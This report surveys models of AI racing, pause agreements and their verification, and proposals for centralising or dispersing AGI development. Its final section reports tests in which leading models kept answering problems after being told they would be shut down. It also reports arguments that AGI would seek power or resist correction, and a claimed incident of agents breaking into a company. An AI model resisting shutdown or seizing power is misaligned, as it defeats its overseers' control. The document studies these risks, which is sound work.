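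Their missile example has a similar weakness. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built fast. This fits a model in which states take risks when they believe they are behind. But by 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and it still expanded its stock to over 1,000 by 1965. The cases show that the mechanism could operate in a real race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the theory and did not test it on races in general.

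Another of their results bears on proliferation. In the basic game, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, each state has less reason to be careful, because its rival's carelessness can undo its own precautions. When the two states' precautions matter equally and enmity is at its maximum, states that do not know anyone's capability may take only half as much care. If several actors had AGI, their situation would resemble this case more than the basic one, since the one that came second could still lose control of its system.

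*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. The distance between rivals matters in this model too, because a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

### Would an informed state want to race?

All these models assume that the race is worth winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is not, even if advocates of an American race are right that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and put their own survival first.

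A decisive advantage over a nuclear power has to include the ability to defeat its deterrent. A rival that understands this has the motive Aguirre describes for attacking the project before it finishes, even at the risk of war. The racing state escapes this danger only if the rival does not grasp the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race. The argument for racing assumes that the rival does grasp the stakes, and a project of this size is hard to hide. If the rival expects to win, it must be close enough to make the racing state's victory uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

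The advantage also has to arrive suddenly, or other states would keep pace or step in. Sudden progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner too if it escaped control. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would hold the same decisive advantage over their own country, so a state that raced to protect democracy could end up losing its own.

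Katzke and Futerman conclude that if racing is that dangerous, states face what they call a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

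These payoffs determine how much a state must trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a mutual race is compared with mutual restraint, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will hold back, so imperfect verification could be good enough.

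A state may still have good reasons to doubt its rival's restraint, and another example in the same paper shows that even a little doubt can lead it to race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, against 11% in the table of payoffs. The thresholds differ because the two examples assume different levels of danger from racing. Here, going first removes the Chinese threat but carries a 10% risk. If war, loss of control and a coup at home together raised that risk to 50%, being half sure of China's restraint would be enough for the United States to hold back.

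So the argument works best on governments that already believe racing is very dangerous, and they must also believe that their rivals agree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. An article in the defence and strategy publication War on the Rocks is more doubtful about the comparison with arms control. Some arms-control treaties rest partly on each side accepting that it can't escape the other's weapons. The parties to a race may have no such reason to settle if the race could end in a lasting monopoly.

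### Monitoring that endangers the monitored

No promise can bind a state that thinks its survival is at stake, so Katzke and Futerman rely on verification. Verification has its own obstacle, which Coe and Vaynman use in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) to explain why states rarely agree to limit weapons even when they would all save money by not building them.

In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret and another wants assurance that it has not. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which requires a minimum level of openness. But inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it, so there is also a maximum, above which the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. When the technology is small, easy to hide or mixed up with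 other military secrets, the minimum can exceed the maximum.

The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how slow the response. The inspected state could open itself further until the other was satisfied, and both would save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which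 spies could count without inspections. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

Inspecting an AI laboratory looks harder than counting warships. To tell whether a training run is of a forbidden kind, an inspector may have to see the code, data or method that a rival would want to steal. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, to look different from ordinary commercial AI and to have no role in the economy until it succeeds. They acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would undermine their argument. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone, as in Forethought's simulations, would undermine it severely, because it could happen on chips that a company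 already runs for its customers.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that when satellites and AI make an agreement easier to check, they can also make espionage more effective, and the added threat to security may cancel the benefit.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Two states that agree to pause each need enough time to react if the other cheats. The response window is the time a party has to act after a rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long this window would be and how it changes as the pause goes on.

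The model has a leading country and a follower. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The pause begins at the start of this period, before AGI as the term is used here.

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, at speed a, and it picks up what the leader has already worked out, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap, the follower's speed is a + δG. When the leader halts, the time the follower needs to draw level is

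T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a at the moment of the halt.

Copying slows as there is less left to copy, so a follower can take longer to catch a halted leader than the length of its initial lag. Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, and the simple formula gives both figures only if copying supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. In the month after the halt, the follower still moves at nearly its old speed. Halfway across the gap it moves at about 60% of that speed, and just before it catches up it relies almost entirely on its own research and moves at about 20%.

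A country that halts alone therefore has a year before it loses the lead. If it slows down instead, it can keep the lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, this requires spending only 0.86% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

Keeping the lead does not make the world safe, though. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but with the follower racing, it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. This is because the delay comes late, when the systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same level. A leader's caution can therefore increase the global risk when its rival is reckless, which supports Aguirre's view that the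 pressure to race matters as well as the number of racers.

### The agreement and its clock

Gan models the agreement as a game between the two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances in secret and the other fails to respond in time, the one that advanced gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

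Monitoring turns up proof of cheating at a rate of m findings a month. The chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw), and a country that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w.

Cooperation is supportable if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from pausing instead of racing. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m and the gain is 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. With m at that limit, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

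At the start the window is 12 months and the agreement passes easily. But compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though neither country uses it to improve its AI. The capability gap stays the same, so a follower that breaks out later has far more chips with which to close it, and catches up sooner. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so after two years the follower's own research would be four times as fast. Its catch-up time only halves, because most of its early progress comes from copying, which does not get faster with more chips.

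| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window passes its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. An observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change over that time.

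The date moves a good deal with the terms of the agreement and the position of the rivals.

| Change from Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
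| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower, still six months behind, has as much compute as the leader | never supportable |

With monitoring at half cost, Gan's game stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, because after that point the pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up. Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, so each country gains more by keeping the agreement and less by breaking it, and a window of 5.44 months is enough.

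A follower with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement between such rivals can begin only if monitoring gets cheaper. This complicates the idea that a centralised field is easier to curtail, because two near-equal powers, the fewest a race can have, have less time to catch each other cheating than a clear leader and a distant follower do. The gap between real developers has to be measured, and the main example overstates it if followers do much of their own research. *The IAEA Solution* describes another way inequality helps, in which the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one technology.

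Gan takes the growth of compute as given, and the follower's window shrinks in this model only because compute grows. If the agreement also stopped both sides from installing new chips, the window would no longer shrink. Better algorithms developed in secret could still shorten it, and so could leaks through the inspections, since the follower catches up sooner if it can copy faster. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

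### What the dates rest on

Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the leader's own 12-month window, and describes the results as dates for one illustrative scenario. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A proposes a pause between the United States and China. The lag and the catch-up time determine how much copying matters. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula would attribute 94% of the follower's initial progress to copying if the lag were four months, and 58% if it were eight. The model therefore cannot show that a real agreement would last 19 months, or that it would last at all. It does show that a steady gap in capability is a poor guide to safety when compute keeps growing, a conclusion that depends much less on the chosen numbers.

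The agreement game puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race, rather than using the 75% figure. Gan presents these as the risks that governments perceive. Under the scenario's own risks, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep pausing than race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, but cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, pausing gains the countries so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

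The game also gives both countries an incentive to cheat, which Katzke and Futerman deny that informed states would have. The disagreement is about how dangerous it is for one country to advance alone. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, raising the risk of catastrophe from a lone advance from 20% to more than 34% would make cheating worth less than the payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, and the agreement depends on which one each government believes.

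Deterrence in the game can also leave cheating likely to succeed. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable on average has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either side is willing to pay for. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the two sides may never reach an agreement, even one that both could keep.

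The benefit of a pause depends on what happens after it. For the main figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish its programme can end the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against it. On that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If both countries' programmes run to completion, the same pause leaves a 79% chance. Most of the reduction therefore depends on the first country being able to stop the other, which is the second of Aguirre's four ways for a race to finish.

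Gan's game has only two countries. A third that had not signed the agreement could keep copying from the frontier that the other two had agreed to freeze. If it started where Gan's follower does, it would catch up within a year. Even if the signatories noticed from the first day, they would have to choose between ending their pause and stopping the third country by other means.

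## Arguments for and against centralising AGI development

There are several reasons to expect centralisation to make a runaway easier to curtail. The simplest is that fewer developers would have to agree to stop. A third country that never signs a pause can end it for the two that did, and every additional AGI developer poses the same problem. A developer with no domestic rival can also pause without losing customers to one, and it has fewer copies of the weights to protect. Its leaders can halt the work with a single order, whereas several developers would have to negotiate.

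A rough calculation shows how much difference that single order could make. Suppose AI begins to improve itself at an alarming rate, and the leaders of each AGI project have a 50% chance of stopping when they see the evidence. With one project, the chance of a halt is 50%. With five projects that decide independently, the chance that all stop is about 3%. Accidents also become more likely with more projects, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If each project has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of five does so is 41%. The true differences would be smaller because real projects would not be independent. One company's halt might persuade the others to stop, and companies that use similar methods and data would tend to make the same mistakes.

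A single project still has a 50% chance of carrying on, though, and if its leaders misjudge the danger, nobody can correct them. If five governments run the project together and any of them can halt it, the chance of a halt rises to 97%, because all five must agree to continue, whereas five separate developers would all have to agree to stop. How much centralisation helps therefore depends on who inside the project can halt it, as well as on how many projects there are.

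### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Davidson considered whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI efforts. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure of this, but they think it is a mistake to be very confident that a merger would be good.

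A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, although teams inside one project might still compete. The size of the benefit depends on how well governments could regulate the companies if they stayed separate. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could probably curb the worst of the racing. They also see some good in competition, since rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. But they acknowledge that good regulation is hard in such a young field. If it fails, the case for a merger is stronger.

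Centralising AGI development could ease or intensify the race with China. By pooling Western compute, a merged project might extend the American lead, which would leave more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China could merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Even with a long lead, a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to stop. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralising to intensify the race on balance. They could be wrong if China lacks the compute to speed up, but it would then have more reason to turn to theft or sabotage.

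A single merged AGI project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But a thief would gain more by breaking in, so hostile states would try harder and might start before the defences were ready. The project might even be easier to penetrate if it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies did in total. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to keep the model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to steal them. That would help limit proliferation, but would still leave the weights exposed to the state that the United States is racing. Governments could also provide or require strong security at several companies, which would remove much of the advantage of merging.

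### A controller with no rival

The leaders of a project without rivals are under no pressure to race, but they may have other reasons to continue from AGI to superintelligence. They may expect superintelligence to cure diseases, make them rich or put them beyond the reach of their opponents. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion is large enough. The prospect of that much power would be just as tempting to leaders who had no rivals.

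Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. The one-project analysis explains how a merger would raise that risk. A monopolist can keep its best systems for itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell them to keep up. With fewer outside experts to examine the AI, someone could more easily train it to be secretly loyal to particular people. And since there is only one president, a single project would probably be more closely tied to the executive than any of several companies would.

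A coup could also cause its leaders to lose control of AI unintentionally. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting one would have to trust AI systems to take power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, the attempt would make it easy for them to keep that power. This weakens the argument that a small group's ambition would at least protect against losing control to AI.

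Supporters of a merger can reply that a well-designed project would guard against all this. A charter could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies, require it to publish its risk analyses, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson like these ideas but consider them less reliable than competition, because a company that stops selling good products loses out to its rivals, whereas a government can reverse a policy. They had seen no plan nearly robust enough to restrain a project that already had enormous power.

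Several projects would not guarantee a balance of power either, since the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If chips grow 3.3-fold and software efficiency threefold each year, a factor of ten is about a year's progress. At ten times the present pace, it would be about five weeks. The rule would keep the leader from becoming too powerful to resist, but near-frontier weights could not be recalled once sold.

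The conclusion against a merger is therefore compatible with much of Aguirre's claim. A single project could be easier to halt and still be a bad idea, because its leaders could misuse the power that makes it easy to halt. Aguirre, who counts concentrated power among AGI's main harms, could accept both points.

### Centralisation that nobody chooses

AI could concentrate power even if every government rejected a merger. Rulers and employers have depended on people who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press. AI developers have much more control over their systems. They choose an AI's training data, can test it in millions of situations, resetting it after each one, and can alter its internal workings directly. If these methods keep working as AI improves, anyone with enough money can buy capable AI that obeys them, and a government can monitor its citizens without employing many informers.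 The cost of training also favours large organisations. Power could still spread, mainly because a trained model costs far less to run than to train, so everyone could use its skills cheaply if its owner is willing to sell them.

Regulation can reduce the concentration or increase it. A pause that binds all the leading laboratories lets others catch up, but if it binds only half of them, the rest pull ahead. Any political faction would want to control a panel with broad discretion over who may use AI, and for what. The panel would also have an interest in never declaring the danger over, since its authority would depend on the danger. Legislators could limit the panel to narrow, objective safety grounds, but a regulator that can act only on grounds listed in advance may be unable to stop a runaway that takes a form nobody foresaw.

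The argument assumes that AI is easy to control. If it is, the leaders of a central project could stop runaway AI development, and the main danger is what they would do with AI that obeys them. If it isn't, they might order a halt and find that the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. An AI able to work independently could also use its developers' methods on itself, altering its own weights or directing its copies. Disagreement about how easy AI is to control therefore leads to disagreement about whether to merge projects. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but accept that their verdict could be wrong if the danger from AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technologies outweighs the danger from concentrated power.

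### A national project, a multinational body or licensed companies

Aguirre's warning that housing AGI would invite attack applies to any institution that one state can use against another. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that other powers will see AGI either as out of control and a threat to everyone, or as under control and a threat to any adversary of its owner that is developing AGI more slowly. He can imagine AGI going well if many stakeholders governed it by mutual agreement and kept it from becoming superintelligence, but he thinks present circumstances rule this out.

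A national project fits his description most closely. The head of government could order it to stop, but could also insist on continuing. Rival states would have no say, and excluded allies would also have reason to worry. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are meant to reduce this alarm by giving several countries a share in the decisions. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed international control of atomic energy, is a precedent.

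Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out one such proposal in detail. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up a global network of communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. The note tentatively concludes that this would be better than a purely American project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. Much of the project's appeal is that a monopoly would let it slow down during an intelligence explosion, when even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

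The voting rules show how hard it is to give other countries a real veto and still attract the United States. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one. The plan's examples of major decisions include the aims given to the AI, its deployment and the release of its weights, but not whether to train a more capable system. Unless the members added that decision to the list, the United States could go ahead with training over everyone else's objections.

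The plan has two physical safeguards against this. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. But half of the data centres would be in the United States. If it disabled the switches for those and the other countries shut down the rest, it would still have half the compute, and in Forethought's earlier simulations an intelligence explosion can happen with no growth in compute. Splitting the weights gives the least protection while the project is running the model, since computers ordinarily have to decrypt weights to use them.

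The plan would also bring AGI closer. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen, to stay well ahead of competitors, and it would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts an earlier AGI in exchange for more control, including the ability to stop and start development. That is a good trade only if members actually stop when they need to, and outside states would see the acceleration long before any restraint. Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could join later. Countries that stopped frontier training would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Others would lose all AI-related trade with members.

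A body led by the United Nations would alarm fewer states, since China would be more likely to take part, but the permanent members of the Security Council could deadlock it. If the deadlock kept the project idle, it would curtail development for as long as no participant left to build AGI alone.

The remaining option is to license a few companies and require them to get a regulator's approval before training a significantly more capable system. Hadshar and Davidson mention such a rule as a way to govern several projects. The regulator could stop all of them by refusing to approve the next step, and each company's experts could still expose wrongdoing at the others. A foreign government would probably find this less threatening than a state project with the same machines, though it could not be sure that the companies were not working for the state. But Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the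 cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *d/acc* (2025) that governments would by default exempt their armed forces and the companies that work closely with them, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

| Form | Who could stop it | Whom it would alarm | How a halt could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The head of government | Rival states, excluded allies, citizens who fear a coup | The few people in charge want to continue |
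| Multinational body | Members with vetoes or kill switches | Major powers outside it | The main host takes over, or a member leaves to build alone |
| Licensed companies | The regulator | Rival states, though probably less than a state project would | Companies influence the regulator, or military work is exempt |

A multinational body most resembles the five partners with vetoes, but only if the vetoes cover further training and the host cannot override them. It is also the only one of these forms that would require a treaty between governments, so it may well be set up too late.

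### The case for dispersed power

Buterin doubts that a central authority would make AI safer, because the danger often comes from central authorities themselves. He gives the example of Covid-19, writing that research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He wants people to speed up technologies that are better for protection than destruction and don't give central authorities more power. He calls this approach d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

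*d/acc* explicitly states that this works only if defence is easy. Independent communities can then live alongside one another, but if attack is easy, Buterin expects a war of all against all that ends with the strongest in charge. He therefore also criticises people who want to spread AI widely without working on defence.

He applied the idea to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, a superintelligent AI kills most people in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He estimates that better air filtering could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, prompt warning of infection threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which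 he says is enough to stop even measles from spreading. Software developers could fix flaws before release if they had the same bug-finding AI as their attackers. Imperfect defences might be enough, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

These defences depend on three conditions. Some local authorities must run their own security, independently of the leading AI. The AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once by hacking. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. On this view, a race to make one country's AI dominant increases the danger, and so does blanket hostility to open-weight models, though he doesn't think openness justifies speeding up frontier AI.

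In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) defends the AI 2027 scenario, which he helped to write. He thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, and fears that a defender six months behind would lose during a fast takeoff. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an AI that was really on people's side, and he expects that making one would take more than three months. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* likewise suggests that a small difference in intelligence could produce a very large difference in offensive power.

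Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that taking over and building physical infrastructure would both take years, so a six-month gap might not matter much. He also took Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose a single AGI project. Finnveden countered that several unaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another participant doubted that even hundreds of companies would provide real variety, since they would train on similar data with similar methods. Dispersed power therefore works only if defence is easy, the defenders keep close to the leader, and some of their AI systems are both trustworthy and different enough not to fail together.

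Nobody has tested these arguments on superintelligence. Buterin calls his own speculative, and his estimates for disease control are for a combination of measures that no country has yet adopted. The sizes of the leads matter as much as the technology, and both sides are guessing at them.

Even if Buterin is right, his defences would help people survive a hostile superintelligence but would not prevent AGI from becoming one. Aguirre accepts in *Keep the Future Human* that good AI might help contain dangerous AI, but only if people gave it so much authority that they lost control in another way. Buterin prefers AI tools to autonomous AI, and following that preference would avoid the combination of wide proliferation and high autonomy that Aguirre fears most.

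Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* also favours slowing the development of superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. If liability laws proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed a permit every week. The permits would cover every device or none, so no signatory could exempt a favoured laboratory. Any one body could halt the work by withholding its signature, whether for good reason, by mistake or for political advantage. This arrangement would centralise the power to stop AI development while leaving many developers able to build AI.

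## Tests and incidents of AI systems seeking power or spreading

A switch on the world's AI chips, such as the one Buterin proposes, can stop only AI systems that run on chips it controls. Aguirre's claim about proliferation is that people could hardly keep AGI systems from making themselves more powerful, and these systems may have moved beyond any such switch. The claim is true only if some of them try to gain power, they are able to, and nobody can stop enough of them. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether they would try. More recently, researchers have tested how well AI systems can resist shutdown and copy themselves, and in July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's own agents broke into another company.

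### Why almost any goal might favour power

An instrumental goal is something that an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that capable AI systems would share a few of these goals whatever their makers had asked for. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes would both do better if they stayed in operation, controlled more computers and reasoned more clearly. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that can improve itself probably will, because being smarter would probably help it get more of whatever it wants. On this view, any autonomous AGI with an unfinished aim would be enough for Aguirre's fear to come true, even if nobody designed it to seek power.

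In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically. Their agent moves between states that carry different rewards and always takes the best route. In a simple case, one choice switches the agent off, which is a single final state, and the other keeps it on and able to reach any of three final states. If the four rewards are assigned at random, the highest lands on "off" one time in four, so staying on is better the other three times. The theorem shows that in larger environments with the same kind of imbalance, most possible reward functions favour the choice that keeps more options open.

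This result is about perfect agents and how many possible goals favour an action. It does not show which goals training produces. A more powerful position is also not always worth reaching. The paper measures the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In a small example in an appendix, one step leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the step toward less power is more often the best one.

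The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they had some bias toward leaving less to chance, keeping their desires unchanged and keeping their options open, but no general bias toward gathering resources or improving themselves, the two goals that matter most for a runaway.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the step from "this would help the agent" to "the agent will do it". An agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want, so staying switched on could serve one goal and defeat another. The argument that an agent will resist shutdown also has to hold in the case people worry about, where the agent would cause a catastrophe by staying on. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so many agents would have reason to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, prefers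 to eat something foul it finds in the street, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. A request to shut down can change an AI's preferences in a similar way, partly because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extended Turner's approach to trained agents by assuming that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad considers this assumption implausible because models learn general concepts that carry over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

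These criticisms considerably weaken the claim that AGI would seek power by default, but they do less to weaken the claim about proliferation. The AIs that Thorstad expects to shut down willingly care at least somewhat about human wishes. Developers can try to train a system to care, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove that training. The argument for instrumental goals could therefore be right about some AGIs even if it is wrong about most.

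### Would an AGI want a successor?

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AGI that cares about its present goals has a reason to refuse to build a more capable successor. If people cannot ensure that a more capable system will share their goals, an AGI may not be able to either. The successor could then outmatch the AGI and use that advantage for something the AGI does not value.

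It is not obvious that an AI could protect its goals by improving itself in small steps and going back to the earlier version if they changed. As Salib points out, the changed version would want to preserve its new goals, so it would not want to go back. The AI would have to catch the change before it happened, which it might be unable to do unless it understood its own inner workings very well. The instrumental goals of self-improvement and goal preservation therefore conflict, since an AI that becomes more intelligent puts its current goals at risk. Gallow's results favour Salib's side of this conflict, because they include a bias toward preserving desires but not toward self-improvement.

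Salib told Lawfare's podcast that recursive self-improvement is somewhat less dangerous if AI systems can understand the risk before they can improve themselves. If the ability to self-improve comes first, they may go ahead without seeing the problem. His argument also loses its force once an AI knows how to give a successor its own goals, which better AI researchers would presumably work out sooner.

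Some improvements barely raise the problem, because an AGI could obtain more chips, run faster or run more copies of the same weights without changing its goals. The doubling-time formula requires only more researchers of equal ability, so an AGI could speed up progress considerably before it had to build a mind unlike its own.

Even if Salib is right about most AGIs, a few exceptions may be enough for self-improvement to go ahead. Suppose one AGI in a hundred would build a successor whose goals it could not vouch for. If each AGI decides independently, the chance that at least one is willing is 3% with three AGIs and 95% with 300. Copies of a single model would tend to decide alike, which lowers the 95% figure. But their owners would differ more, and an owner who wants a better model can order the AGI to build it or retrain the AGI until it agrees (the "ask it to, or let it" of Aguirre's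 essay). Salib's objection is therefore weaker when many people hold the weights than when a few AGIs make their own decisions.

An AGI that is willing to improve itself might still fail. It needs chips for experiments, and the unwilling AGIs would have reason to obstruct it because its successor would threaten their goals too. Chalmers similarly suggests that other machines might hold an ambitious one in check. The reply to Salib therefore implies that an attempt at self-improvement is very likely in a world full of AGIs, but it doesn't establish how far the attempt would get.

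### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

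Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown requests lowered it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered this to 2%.

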